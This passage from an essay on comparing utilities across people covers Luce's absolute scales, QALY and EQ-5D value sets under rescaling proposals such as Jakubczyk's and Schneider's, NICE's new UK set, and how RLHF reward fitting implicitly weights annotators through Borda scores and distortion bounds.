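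Caradonna and Raines use a common unit to justify adding people's utilities. A planner who compares gains in that unit but not levels, accepts the Pareto condition, ranks any two states using only people's utilities in those states, and ignores who has which utility function must rank states by the sum of utilities. The last condition gives everyone equal weight, so it is reasonable only if a unit matters equally to each person.

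The theorem doesn't help us choose the unit, and Caradonna and Raines accept that this choice requires further economic or ethical considerations. In the example where Ben is poor, the common unit could be a dollar for each person or a package of one dollar for Ann and ten cents for Ben. With the second unit, each of Ben's dollars counts ten times as much as one of Ann's. To choose between these units, we would have to decide how much Ben's dollars should count relative to Ann's, which is the question we started with.

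### Choosing between two taxes

Caradonna and Raines also apply their test to a method that economists use to assess taxes. Three households buy two goods that cost $1 each. Two households each have an income of 1 and spend 20% and 50% of it, respectively, on the first good. The third household has an income of 2 and spends 80% of it on the first good. The government can tax either good to raise the same small amount of revenue.

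A money metric measures a household's utility by how much money it would need, at fixed reference prices, to be as well off as it is now. In the example, the reference price of the first good is twice that of the second. Per unit of revenue, the sum of the money metrics falls by 1.55 if the government taxes the first good and by 1.31 if it taxes the second, so taxing the second good looks better. But the three money metrics fail the gradient test, even though they use the same reference prices.

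A proportional increase in everything a household consumes can serve as a shared unit for these households. This unit expresses each household's loss as a share of its income, so a dollar lost by the richer household counts half as much as a dollar lost by the poorer one. The total loss is now 0.65 from taxing the first good and 0.88 from taxing the second, so the choice reverses in favor of taxing the first.

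This is a serious problem for anyone who adds up money metrics, a practice the economist Paul Samuelson had already called a "perversion". But it is a weaker argument for taxing the first good, because the same households have other common units. One of them adds t to the square root of a household's consumption of the second good. In that unit the losses are 0.75 and 0.66, so the government should tax the second good instead.

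### Receiving two things at once

Duncan Luce, whose work on thresholds came up earlier, later looked for a unit within each person's own preferences. Luce (2010), in *Interpersonal comparisons of utility for 2 of 3 types of people*, considers the joint receipt of two things, such as a cheque and a bill that arrive in the same post. He writes x ⊕ y for receiving both x and y. The obvious assumption is that their utilities add up. But theories of gambling multiply as well as add, since they multiply the utility of a prize by the weight of its chance, and Luce allows joint receipt to involve multiplication too. Under standard assumptions, utility must then satisfy

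U(x ⊕ y) = U(x) + U(y) + δU(x)U(y),

where the status quo has utility 0 and δ is −1, 0 or 1 depending on the person. If δ is 0, utilities simply add up. Two gains together are worth more than their sum to someone with a δ of 1, and less to someone with a δ of −1. For these two types, the quantity V = 1 + δU is multiplicative, meaning that V(x ⊕ y) = V(x)V(y).

The product term in the equation fixes the unit. Suppose two gifts are each worth 0.5 to a person with a δ of −1, so that together they are worth 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.75. If we double this person's utilities, each gift is worth 1 and the pair is worth 1.5, but the equation gives 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, so the doubled scale doesn't satisfy it. Luce calls a scale that can't be changed in this way absolute, and hypothesizes that x gives Ann the same utility as y gives Ben if x's value on Ann's absolute scale equals y's value on Ben's. People with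 a δ of 0 have no absolute scale, since the equation still holds when their utilities are doubled, so Luce can't compare them with anyone.

Two further assumptions connect joint receipt to gambling. First, the utility of a chance at a single gain is the gain's utility times a weight for the chance. Second, a sure gift together with a chance of something extra is as good as a gamble that yields either the gift and the extra or just the gift. Under these assumptions, δ determines a person's attitude to risk. If receiving two sums of money together is as good as receiving their total, the utility of gaining x dollars takes one of three forms, where α is a positive constant that varies from person to person.

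| Type | δ | Utility of x dollars | Limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Risk averse | −1 | 1 − e^(−αx) | always below 1 |
| Risk neutral | 0 | αx | none |
| Risk seeking | 1 | e^(αx) − 1 | always above −1 |

Comparisons between risk-averse and risk-seeking people work only for utilities between −1 and 1, and they can give odd results even within that range. Suppose Ann is risk seeking, Ben is risk averse, and each receives two gifts worth 0.5 each. Each gift alone is worth the same to both people, but the two together are worth 1.25 to Ann and 0.75 to Ben, and no amount of money could raise Ben's utility to 1.25.

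The absolute scale also rests on a convention. Luce's equation at first has an arbitrary coefficient in place of δ, and he then rescales each person's utility until the coefficient is 1 or −1. If we doubled Ben's utilities and halved his coefficient, the equation would describe his choices equally well. So Luce equalises the coefficients much as the zero–one rule equalises ranges. For risk-averse people, his scale puts the status quo at 0 and the upper limit of utility at 1. It therefore assumes that the difference in utility between the two is the same for everyone, and nothing about joint receipt supports that assumption.

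The scale also turns small differences in caution into large differences in how much each person's money counts. Suppose Ann and Ben are both risk averse, Ann with an α of 0.01 and Ben with 0.001, and both treat a coin toss as an even chance. Ann would exchange a 50% chance of $100 for a certain $38, and Ben would want $49. On Luce's scale, two risk-averse people get the same utility when their values of αx are equal, so $1 for Ann counts as much as $10 for Ben. Luce conjectures that richer people have a smaller α, which would mean that it takes more money to benefit them equally. Although that may be true on average, Ann's dollars would still count for ten times as much as Ben's if the two were equally rich and she merely disliked gambling more. Anyone who shares Arrow's and Rawls's view that attitudes to gambling have no moral significance will reject this result.

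### Which type is a person?

In one of Luce's two tests, a person chooses between a single coin toss for two prizes together and a separate toss for each prize. Risk-averse people prefer separate tosses, risk-seeking people prefer the single toss, and risk-neutral people have no preference. Any uncertain event can replace the coin, as long as the separate gambles use independent repetitions of it.

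The other test compares two even-chance bets with the same average but different spreads. One pair is $160 or $50 against $140 or $70, and another is $1,900 or $60 against $1,050 or $910. Risk-averse people take the second bet in each pair and risk-seeking people take the first. This test is simpler, but it requires an event that the person considers exactly as likely to happen as not.

Luce didn't know how common the types are. He considered himself risk averse, and informal polls at three of his talks suggested that most academics are too, with a few risk seekers and hardly anyone risk neutral. He also guessed that one person's type may vary between areas of life, such as money, sport and food. If so, each person has several absolute scales, and someone would have to decide which to use for a choice that involves more than one area.

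In *Behavioral assumptions for a class of utility theories* (2010), Luce set out the experiments his theory needed. He cited George Karabatsos's 2005 reanalysis of earlier data as evidence that simple additivity doesn't hold across the people studied. This counts against treating everyone as risk neutral, but it doesn't show that the other two types exist. A year later, in *Inherent individual differences in utility*, Luce acknowledged that nobody had yet shown that people fall into these types.

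Kellen, Mata and Davis-Stober (2017) provided later data relevant to the second test in *Individual classification of strong risk attitudes*. They classified people by their choices between options with the same expected value and different spreads. Earlier studies, which mostly compared a gamble with a sure thing, had found that people tend to avoid risk with gains and seek it with losses. Kellen and colleagues reanalysed published data and ran a new study, and found this reversal in only a minority of people. This is mildly encouraging for Luce, whose basic theory gives each person the same attitude to gains and losses. Older adults also seemed more risk seeking than younger ones for certain pairs of lotteries. If people's types change with age, Luce's method may not put even one person's utilities at 30 and at 70 on the same kind of scale.

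### Why friends agree about who wants something more

Most people compare utilities every day without any such theory. Someone gives up an evening out because it means more to their spouse, and the spouse agrees. Narens and Luce (1983), in *How We May Have Been Misled into Believing in the Interpersonal Comparability of Utility*, suspect that this kind of agreement, which grows as people get to know each other, is the main reason we believe such comparisons are possible. They argue that two people can agree completely on a comparison even if there is no fact that makes it correct.

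In their model, Ann and Ben each know their own utilities, estimate the other's, and compare the two. On the original scales, option B is worth 1 to each of them. Suppose Ann multiplies Ben's utilities by ten before comparing them with hers, and Ben divides hers by ten before comparing them with his. Both then conclude that B means more to Ben, and they agree about every other comparison too. If Ann instead halves his utilities and Ben doubles hers, their preferences are unchanged and they still agree about every comparison, but both now conclude that B means more to Ann.

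Narens and Luce prove that, for any increasing function g, Ann and Ben agree on every comparison if Ann's picture of Ben's utility is g applied to his true utility and Ben's picture of Ann's is the inverse of g applied to hers. If they must also agree about which combinations of outcomes are best for them jointly, and both judge combinations by adding up utilities, then under suitable conditions g must be linear. Every increasing linear function still works, so Ann and Ben could agree just as fully about their joint decisions with a different weight on Ben's utility.

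People can reach such an agreement in many ways. Ann might announce an exchange rate that Ben accepts, or each might start with a guess and adjust it after every disagreement. Narens and Luce constructed one adjustment process in which the final exchange rate depends on the two people's starting guesses and the order of their experiences, and they conjecture that this is generally true. A forceful spouse or an early quarrel could then determine whose wishes the couple regard as stronger.

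The argument does not prove that comparisons are impossible. In the model, Ann and Ben have no evidence about each other except their preferences, but real couples also see each other laugh, sulk and cry. Narens and Luce quote the economist Ian Little, who thought such behaviour is good evidence of how happy people are compared with others. If he is right, seeing this behaviour may lead couples to the correct exchange rate, though we can't tell from their agreement alone whether it has.

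Narens and Luce therefore propose a test with three people. Ann and Ben agree on an exchange rate between their units of utility, then Ben and Carol do so without Ann, and Ann and Carol do so without Ben. If one of Ann's units is worth two of Ben's, and one of Ben's is worth three of Carol's, then one of Ann's should be worth six of Carol's. Narens and Luce expect the rates to be inconsistent. Their evidence is the common experience of introducing two friends who seem sure to get along but don't. This evidence is weak, because friends can clash for many other reasons. Consistent rates wouldn't prove that the units are comparable either, because all three people might have learned the same convention about whose wishes count as strong.

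Luce's absolute scales pass this test automatically, because they assign each person a unit without reference to anyone else. The zero–one rule and any other rule that gives each person a single fixed scale pass for the same reason. A more informative experiment would let pairs of acquaintances agree on their own exchange rates and then compare those rates with the values of α that each person reveals in gambling. A match would give Luce's hypothesis some support independent of his own definition.

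## A scale in practical use: valuing health states

Health services already add up different people's preferences on a common scale. Their unit is a year in full health, which nearly everyone wants more of. The quality-adjusted life year (QALY) counts a year in full health as 1 and being dead as 0, and a year in poorer health usually falls in between. A treatment that gives someone four extra years at a value of 0.5 yields 2 QALYs, as does one that raises another person's health from 0.6 to 0.8 for ten years.

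NICE, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence, uses QALYs to judge which treatments Britain's National Health Service should pay for. Since April 2026 its threshold has been £25,000 to £35,000 per QALY gained.

The values of the health states come from surveys of the public. Many of these surveys use EQ-5D, a questionnaire that covers a person's mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain or discomfort, and anxiety or depression. The older version, EQ-5D-3L, has three levels for each dimension and so describes 243 states. EQ-5D-5L has five levels and describes 3,125. Researchers ask each respondent about a few states, use a statistical model to average the answers, and publish a value set, which gives one number for every state.

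### Trading years for health

In a time trade-off question, an interviewer asks Ann to choose between ten more years of life with moderate pain and a shorter life in full health. The interviewer varies the length of the shorter life until Ann is indifferent. If that happens at six years, moderate pain has a value of 6/10 = 0.6. This calculation assumes that the utility of time spent in a health state is the value of the state times the number of years, so someone who would give up four years out of ten would also give up eight out of twenty.

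Some states are so bad that Ann would rather die at once than spend ten years in them, so no number of healthy years, even zero, would make her indifferent. The interviewer therefore adds ten healthy years to the start of both options. Ann now compares T years in full health with ten years in full health followed by ten in the bad state. If she is indifferent at T = 5, she would give up five healthy years to avoid ten in the bad state. Then 5 = 10 + 10u, so the state has a value of u = −0.5. Janssen, Oppe and colleagues (2013) combined the two kinds of question in *Introducing the composite time trade-off* and tried them on 121 people. EQ-5D surveys now commonly use the combination.

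Since T can't fall below 0, no answer can be lower than −1. An older question, which had no such limit, compared immediate death with T healthy years followed by 10 − T years in the bad state, which gives u = −T/(10 − T). A respondent who is indifferent at T = 9.5 gives the state a value of −19, and at T = 9.75 the value is −39. Jakubczyk (2022), in *What if 0 is not equal to 0?*, reports answers as low as −39 in a Polish survey. Researchers commonly rescaled such answers to between −1 and 0 with a rather arbitrary formula. Without a lower limit or rescaling, one respondent could outweigh dozens of others.

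### Readiness to give up years

Suppose Ann and Ben value three states: constant pain, being unable to walk, and both together. Ann would give up two of her ten years to escape the pain, one to walk again, and three to be rid of both. Ben would give up five years to escape the pain and all ten to walk again, and considers having both worse than being dead. The last two columns apply two alternative scales, explained below.

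| State | Ann | Ben | Average | Equal largest loss | Equal gap to worst state |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full health | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Pain | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.55 |
| Unable to walk | 0.9 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| Both | 0.7 | −0.5 | 0.1 | 0.22 | 0.1 |
| Dead | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If we look only at the health states, Ann and Ben have opposite views. Ann considers pain twice as bad as being unable to walk, and Ben considers it half as bad. But pain has a much higher average value than being unable to walk, because the two states differ by 0.5 for Ben and only 0.1 for Ann. His values span 1.5 points and hers span 0.3, so he has five times her influence on how the two states compare.

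Whether that is unfair to Ann depends on why she gives up so few years. She may not mind poor health much, or she may mind it a great deal and value being alive even more. Schneider (2023), in *Towards a Pluralistic Conception of Value in Health*, imagines a single parent who would spend their whole income on better health but wouldn't give up any time with their children. In Poland, according to Jakubczyk, religious people are less willing to trade away years of life. A time trade-off can't separate these motives from how bad the illness is.

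Ann still has some influence, because her high values pull every health state up relative to death. In a simulation, Schneider found that people with very narrow ranges affected the final values about as much as people with very wide ones, and that people with mid-sized ranges affected them least.

### Giving everyone the same largest gain

Jakubczyk objects to the usual scale with an example of two friends. Rachel thinks the worst EQ-5D state is twice as bad as being dead, and Ross thinks being dead is twice as bad as that state. On the usual scale, Rachel gives the state −1 and Ross gives it 0.5. The average is −0.25, which ranks the state below death even though their opinions are exactly opposed. We could just as well have used the gap between full health and the worst state as the common unit. The same two opinions would then have put the state above death, at 0.2 when converted back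 to the usual scale.

His alternative is to equalise the largest health gain each person could have. Let d be how far a state falls below full health, so that d(dead) = 1 on the usual scale. For each person, we divide every d by the larger of d(worst state) and 1. We then average the results across people and rescale the averages so that being dead has a value of 0 again. Rachel's losses are halved and Ross's stay the same, so death and the worst state tie, each with an average loss of 0.75 before rescaling. This is the zero–one rule applied to a list of states that includes being dead.

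For Ann and Ben, it means dividing Ben's losses by 1.5, so his weight is two thirds of hers. Being unable to walk rises from 0.45 to 0.54 but still ranks below pain.

Jakubczyk applied the method to two Polish surveys. The larger, from 2016, covered a sample of 1,252 people that matched the population in age, sex, education, region and size of locality. Each person valued ten EQ-5D-5L states, and 63% rated the worst state below being dead. In the other survey, 321 people visiting hospital patients each valued 23 EQ-5D-3L states. That survey used the older question, so its negative values had already been transformed by the arbitrary formula.

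He used two kinds of model to estimate values for the states that respondents hadn't valued. One is an ordinary regression, which subtracts a fixed amount from 1 for each problem a state includes. The other is a Bayesian model, which allows for missing and inconsistent answers and for the possibility that an answer of −1 may stand for a lower value. It assumes that people agree about how bad the health states are relative to one another and differ only about where death belongs among them.

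| Survey | Model | Worst state, usual scale | Worst state, rescaled |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EQ-5D-5L | Regression | −0.41 | −0.25 |
| EQ-5D-5L | Bayesian | −0.45 | −0.11 |
| EQ-5D-3L | Regression | about −0.54 | about −0.36 |
| EQ-5D-3L | Bayesian | −0.54 | −0.22 |

The regression figures come from a version that allows for more disagreement about some states than others. Two other versions gave similar changes. The Bayesian changes are larger, probably because that model lets some people's ranges extend below −1, and rescaling then shrinks those people's values more. When Jakubczyk also allowed for people caring less about distant years, the worst EQ-5D-5L state rose from about −0.47 to −0.29. In all the models that did not allow for this, the relative importance of the five dimensions hardly changed.

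The gap between the two scales grows as people disagree more. If everyone rates the worst state below death, the usual method takes the arithmetic mean of people's losses and Jakubczyk's takes the harmonic mean. In his example, Tracy rates the state at 0 and Ted at −10, so their losses are 1 and 11. The arithmetic mean is a loss of 6, which gives the state a value of −5, while the harmonic mean is a loss of 1.83, which gives a value of −0.83. Keeping the usual scale but combining the ratings differently could also limit Ted's influence. Devlin (2017), in *Normative Basis for Selecting the Measure of ‘Average’ Preferences*, points out that there are several ways to combine respondents' utilities. In a large group, a median would give Ted's −10 no more influence than a −1.

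Higher values for poor health favour treatments that prolong life, because an extra year in a bad state counts for more and curing someone in the worst state for a year yields less (1.25 QALYs instead of 1.41).

Jakubczyk calls the effect of the usual scale a bias, but his examples don't show that Rachel's losses are too large. He also shows that if Rachel thinks the worst state is 10% worse than before, the usual average changes by 0.1, while if Ross does, it changes by only 0.025. Under his method the two changes are almost equal. But this comparison already measures each change against the person's own scale, so someone who thinks Rachel really has more to lose will expect a 10% change to matter more in her case.

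Jakubczyk accepts that his scale also depends on what the questionnaire includes. If it didn't mention having both problems, Ben's worst state would be no worse than death, and the method would leave the averages for pain and being unable to walk at 0.65 and 0.45. Listing the combination raises both values, although nobody has changed their mind about either problem.

### Separating quality from length

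Schneider and van Hout (2019), in *Interpersonal comparability of health state utilities*, argue that the gap between full health and the worst health state must be the same for everyone, as well as the gap between full health and death. Dying changes a person's relationships, income and everything else in life, so in their view a comparison with death reveals little about health.

Their procedure ignores death, sets each person's worst health state to 0 and full health to 1, and averages the results. It then rescales these averages to the average of people's original ranges. For Ann and Ben, pain and being unable to walk both average 0.5. The average range is 0.9, so both states end up at 1 − 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55. Ben no longer has more influence than Ann on how the two states compare.

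Schneider tested a later version on 10,000 simulated people. A 45% minority preferred mental health problems to physical ones and had wide ranges. The majority had the opposite preference, which was equally strong relative to their narrower ranges. The usual average matched the minority's preference, with 0.28 for mental problems and 0.26 for physical ones. The new procedure gave 0.24 and 0.30.

In real data the difference was much smaller. Schneider reanalysed 2,985 people's answers to a 1993 British EQ-5D-3L survey. Values rose by 0.022 on average and never changed by more than 0.036, though 156 of the 243 states changed rank. He also recalculated the value set with each respondent removed in turn, expecting people with wide ranges to have more influence on how health states compared. He found no clear pattern of that kind, and the new procedure didn't noticeably equalise influence. The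 usual scale distorts comparisons between illnesses only if people who readily give up years also tend to fear different illnesses than others do.

The survey also showed that a single careless answer can set a person's whole scale. About a quarter of respondents gave their lowest value to a state other than the one with the most severe problems on every dimension.

Jakubczyk illustrates a more basic objection with two people, Alice and Bob. Both give a moderate state 0.1, but Alice gives the worst state 0.05 and Bob −1. As a share of the loss from the worst state, the loss from the moderate state is 0.95 for Alice and 0.45 for Bob, or 0.70 on average. Multiplying by their average range of 1.475 gives a loss of 1.03. The procedure therefore ranks the moderate state below death, although both people rank it above, and would count a treatment that kept them alive in that state as harmful.

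This violates the Pareto condition. It can happen because the procedure averages people's views about health separately from their views about death, so the result is no longer a weighted sum of their utilities. The objection seems decisive for a value set used to judge when prolonging life is worthwhile. Jakubczyk's own method avoids the problem because it multiplies all of a person's losses, including death, by the same factor.

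### Why death stays at zero

Both proposals end up returning to a scale with full health at 1 and death at 0. A health service has to choose between, say, a cancer drug that adds months of life and a painkiller that adds none, so it needs an exchange rate between length and quality of life, which comparing illnesses only with one another can't provide.

Zero is also the natural value of death for any one person. Adding a year of being dead to the end of Ann's life makes it neither better nor worse, so the year must add nothing to the total. Jakubczyk accepts this argument but points out that it applies to each person separately. It doesn't follow that Rachel and Ross lose the same amount by dying.

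Treating those losses as equal therefore needs an ethical defence. Schneider and van Hout suppose that the reason is fairness: a healthy year should count the same whoever lives it, even if people don't all enjoy full health equally. Under Jakubczyk's rescaling, Rachel's healthy year counts half as much as Ross's in the average. Someone who cares about the equal worth of lives could reasonably reject that, even though the finished value set applies to all patients alike. The usual anchors also stay fixed when researchers add a worse state to a questionnaire.

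This is a good argument for the usual scale as a public rule, but it isn't evidence about what people feel. Jakubczyk suggests looking at how consistently people choose. In an invented example, Rachel picks death over the worst state 90% of the time, and Ross picks the worst state over death 70% of the time. If their choices are equally noisy and follow the logistic model, the difference in utility between death and the worst state is about 2.6 times as large for Rachel as for Ross. It is twice as large on the usual scale and the same size for both on the rescaled one. However, a distracted respondent would also choose less consistently, and so would look like someone who cares less.

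### One list and one authority

A common scale is easier to set up for health than for most other settings. Respondents judge states from the same short list, described in the same words, so nobody can widen their range by adding an option. Nearly everyone can accept full health as the best state on the list, and death is a possible outcome for every patient. An institution can also choose one value set and require everyone to use it.

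In *A UK value set for the EQ-5D-5L*, Rowen, Mukuria and Nathan (2026) report a new survey of 1,200 adults about 102 health states. Anxiety or depression and usual activities now affect values more than they did in the 1990s. ISPOR's *A United Kingdom Value Set for the EQ-5D-5L* gives the worst state as −0.567, close to the −0.594 of the old EQ-5D-3L set. An earlier EQ-5D-5L survey for England, *Valuing health-related quality of life*, gave it as −0.285, using a model that combined time trade-offs with another kind of choice task. The difference between the two EQ-5D-5L surveys is larger than the 0.16 difference that rescaling made in the Polish regression, so the choice of yardstick is only one of several decisions that affect the value of the worst state.

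NICE had declined to recommend the values for England. In a 2026 consultation it proposed requiring the new British set, partly because the old one might no longer reflect the general population, as NICE requires. In August, Lamb (2026) reported in *NICE has updated how it values quality of life* that NICE had adopted the change. Writing for the pharmaceutical industry's trade association, Lamb warned that the change could restrict access to medicines that improve quality of life without extending it. NICE had said in its consultation that it would use the flexibility in its existing methods to soften any negative effects.

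## What scale is used when language models learn from human comparisons

Developers of language models also combine many people's preferences, but unlike health economists, who choose their unit openly, they usually don't choose one. In the standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers ask people to compare pairs of outputs and then train the model to produce more of what people picked. The way RLHF fits people's answers sets a scale even if the developers didn't intend one.

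### From comparisons to a reward

*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual procedure. An annotator reads a prompt and two possible outputs, and picks the better one. The developers then fit a single reward model to everybody's answers, which gives each output x a score r(x). They choose the scores that make the answers as likely as possible under the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance of picking x over y is a logistic function of r(x) − r(y). They then train the language model to earn a high average reward, minus a penalty proportional to the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the original model, which measures how much the probabilities of the outputs have changed. If training worked perfectly, each output's new probability would be proportional to its old probability times e^(k·r(x)), where k is larger if the penalty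 is weaker.

A single set of scores cannot represent disagreement between people. If Ann picks A over B and Ben picks B over A, the fit treats their answers like two answers from one undecided person.

### A reward that counts wins

Suppose the four options A, B, C and D are outputs for the same prompt, and Ann and Ben each compare every pair. They always pick the output they prefer, and pick at random when they have no preference, so we count a tie as half a win.

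| Output | Ann | Ben | Total wins | Fitted reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 3 | 0.5 | 3.5 | 1.55 |
| B | 2 | 2.5 | 4.5 | 2.15 |
| C | 0.5 | 2.5 | 3 | 1.26 |
| D | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |

The rewards rank the outputs in the same order as their total wins, and this is true in general. An output's Borda score is the average chance that someone prefers it to a randomly drawn alternative. For A, it is 3.5 out of 6, or 58%. At the best fit, the derivative with respect to A's reward is zero, which means that A's average *predicted* chance of winning equals its actual average. The fitted rewards give A a 35% chance against B, 57% against C and 82% against D, which averages 58%. The predicted average rises with the reward, so an output with a higher Borda score must have a higher reward.

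The mathematician Ernst Zermelo used this equation in the 1920s to rank players in tournaments. In 2023, Anand Siththaranjan and colleagues pointed out what it implies for language models.

We can read the second and third columns as a scale for each person. Ann's step from B to A is worth one point and Ben's step from A to B is worth two, because he ranks C between them. The size of a step therefore depends on how many outputs the person ranks between the two. Ann's preference for A over B counts for a third less than her preference for B over C, although it is nine times as large on her vNM scale.

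With the penalty at k = 1 and equal starting probabilities, the trained model would produce B 48% of the time and A 26%. At k = 5, B's share rises to 94%. Heavy training can therefore make a model almost certain to produce an output that had only a modest lead in the comparisons. Halpern and colleagues' survey also covers the common practice of replacing the annotators' answers for each pair with the majority's choice before fitting. This gives Copeland's rule, which counts how many majority contests an output wins and ignores the margins.

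Borda scores favour outputs that most people find acceptable, such as B, which is Ann's second choice and one of Ben's two favourites. Critics complain that the rule rewards blandness, since an output that some people love and others hate does badly.

The strength of people's preferences does affect the reward if their choices are noisy. Suppose Ann and Ben each follow the logistic formula with the utilities in the original table, 10, 1, 0 and 0 for Ann and 0, 1, 1 and 0 for Ben. Ann then almost always picks A over B, but Ben picks B over A only 73% of the time. A's total rises to 4.0 and B's falls to 3.4, so A wins. Multiplying Ben's utilities by 100 makes his choices perfectly consistent, and B wins by 4.0 to 3.5. Multiplying them by 100 again would change nothing, because Ben already always picks the option he prefers, and each answer counts for at most one win however strong the preference.

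### Rewards that can overrule everybody

The match with Borda scores requires a reward model that can give every output any score. A real reward model has to score outputs that nobody has compared, so it calculates the reward from an output's features. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy, 2026) gives an example with three outputs and a single feature, whose values are 0, 1 and 2. A reward proportional to this feature can rank the outputs only in that order or in reverse. If the feature is length and everyone likes the medium answer best, the reward still ranks the short answer or the long one first.

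More features don't remove the problem. Luise Ge and colleagues proved in 2024 that fitting a linear reward with the Bradley–Terry formula can rank one output above another even when every annotator prefers the second, which violates the Pareto condition. The same few parameters have to fit all pairs, so the reward may get a unanimous pair wrong if that improves the fit to many other comparisons. Nasipuri and colleagues tried penalising a linear reward for each unanimous or majority preference that it reverses. On one set of real annotations, this cut these reversals by about 16%.

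### Rewording an output

Borda scores also depend on which alternatives the annotators see. Suppose three people have Ann's preferences and two have Ben's. If they compare the four original outputs, B wins by 11 to 10. Now suppose we add three slightly reworded versions of B, which everyone likes exactly as much as B. Each new version gives A three more wins, one from each person like Ann. It gives B only 2.5, because all five people are indifferent between B and the new version, and each tie counts as half a win. A now wins by 19 to 18.5.

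This problem is especially likely with language models because developers usually sample candidate outputs from a model, which may give the same answer many times in different words. How often an answer appears then reflects the sampling as well as what people want. Developers can easily remove exact copies, but near-copies are harder to identify.

Ariel Procaccia, Benjamin Schiffer and Shirley Zhang proposed a condition for such cases in 2025. When a near-copy of an output is added, the two should get almost the same reward, and the other rewards should hardly change. They showed that the standard fit violates this condition, and proposed weighting each output by the share of the space of possible outputs that is closer to it than to any other candidate. B and its reworded versions would then split roughly the weight that B had alone. Their proof assumes that people's preferences change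 smoothly as an output changes.

Someone still has to decide which outputs are close together. A bad measure of distance could treat real alternatives as copies, since two answers that differ only by the word "not" are nearly identical as text but opposite in meaning. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord faced a similar difficulty when they gave each option a size so that dividing an option wouldn't change the variance.

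### The same answers from different populations

Even perfect data about how often people choose each output may not reveal which output has the higher average utility. Suppose people choose between a short answer and a long one.

- In the first population, two thirds of the people mildly prefer the short answer and pick it 74.5% of the time. The other third strongly prefer the long one and pick it 99% of the time.
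- In the second population, the two answers trade places.

In both populations, people pick each answer exactly half the time. If everyone's choices follow the logistic formula with the same noise, a mild preference corresponds to a utility gap of 1.07 and a strong one to a gap of 4.60. The long answer's average utility is therefore 0.82 higher than the short answer's in the first population and 0.82 lower in the second. No method based only on the overall frequencies can distinguish the two populations.

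This happens because the logistic curve flattens out. The strong preference is more than four times as large as the mild one, but it moves the probability of choosing an answer only twice as far from 50%. If that probability rose in a straight line with the utility gap, we could calculate the average gap exactly from the frequencies. Ioannis Caragiannis and Procaccia studied a simpler model of this kind in 2011, in which each person's utilities add up to 1 and the person votes for an option with a probability equal to its utility. The number of votes for an option is then an unbiased estimate of its total utility.

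The resulting errors can be large. *The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) considers a population in which 70% of people prefer one option by 1 unit and the other 30% prefer the alternative by M units. If M is 10, the first option's average utility is 2.3 units lower, but people choose it 51% of the time, so it gets the higher reward. Raising M can make the loss in average utility arbitrarily large without changing the fitted ranking.

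### Distortion and normalised utilities

Procaccia and Jeffrey Rosenschein introduced distortion into voting theory in 2006 to measure how much a method can lose in this way. They considered voting rules that use only people's rankings. A rule's distortion is the worst-case ratio of the highest average utility that any option provides to the average utility of the option the rule picks. A rule with a distortion of 2 always picks an option that provides at least half of the best possible average utility.

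Without a common scale, distortion has no limit. If Ann prefers A to B and Ben prefers B to A, then with either choice, one of them could lose a million times as much utility as the other gains. Voting theorists therefore assume normalised utilities, usually unit-sum and sometimes unit-range (the zero–one rule). Their version of unit-sum requires each voter's utilities to be non-negative and add up to 1, but allows a voter's worst option to be worth more than 0.

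Plurality voting picks the option that the most people rank first. With m options and n voters, at least n/m voters rank the winner first. Under unit-sum, a voter's favourite is worth at least 1/m, so the winner's total utility is at least n/m². No option can have a total above n, so the distortion is at most m². *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* (Alipour and Goyal, 2026) states that no rule that always picks a single winner can improve on this by more than a constant factor.

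Borda's distortion is unbounded even under unit-sum. Suppose half the voters rank four options as w, x, z, y and the other half as y, x, z, w. Then x has the highest Borda score, an average of 2 against 1.5 for w and y. If every voter values only their favourite, x is worth nothing to anyone, while w and y have an average utility of 0.5. Plurality, which counts only first choices, therefore beats Borda by this standard. Alipour and Goyal think such odd results have limited distortion theory's influence on real voting systems.

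Aziz lists several reasons for normalising utilities besides the equal say and protection against inflated reports mentioned earlier. One might care about what fraction of their greatest possible happiness people get, or interpret a utility as the probability that a person likes an option. Another reason, which he calls somewhat "self-serving", is that theorists can't prove useful guarantees if utilities have no limit.

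His own addition is more interesting because it needs no comparison between people. If a rule picks an option with at least half of the highest possible total of normalised utilities, no other option can give everybody at least twice as much and somebody more than twice as much, since its total would exceed the highest possible. This guarantee holds on every scale with the same zeros, because multiplying one person's utilities by a constant doesn't affect whether an option doubles them. But the guarantee is too weak to help us choose between A and B, which both meet it in its strictest form, since neither is better for both Ann and Ben.

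### How much language models can lose

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, apply the idea to training from comparisons. They assume that every user's utilities lie between 0 and 1, and that a user picks x over y with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−β[u(x) − u(y)])).

The parameter β is the same for everyone, and a higher β means less noise. This noise makes distortion much less of a problem than in ordinary voting. In the Borda example, voters who value only their favourite would choose at random among the other three options. If they nearly always pick their favourite when it is offered, x's average score falls from 2 to 1 and x no longer wins.

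Some loss remains. If each user answers only one comparison, Gölz and colleagues prove that with enough possible outputs no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β)),

which is close to β/2 when β is large. They suggest a value of about 4.6 for β, which means that someone picks a worthless output over a perfect one 1% of the time. The bound is then 2.34.

A population of the kind used in the proof shows where this number comes from. About 2.3% of users value one special output at 1 and all others at 0. Everyone else values the special output at 0 and each of the others at 0.01. The minority's preference is 100 times as strong as the majority's, but it moves their choices only 43 times as far from 50%, so a minority of this size exactly balances the majority. Users as a whole then choose each output half the time in every pair, so no method can find the special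 one except by guessing. The special output's average utility is 0.023, which is 2.34 times the others' average of 0.0098.

The bound approaches 1 when choices are very noisy, because the logistic curve is almost straight over a short distance. With enough answers, very noisy ones therefore reveal the averages better than the same number of consistent ones.

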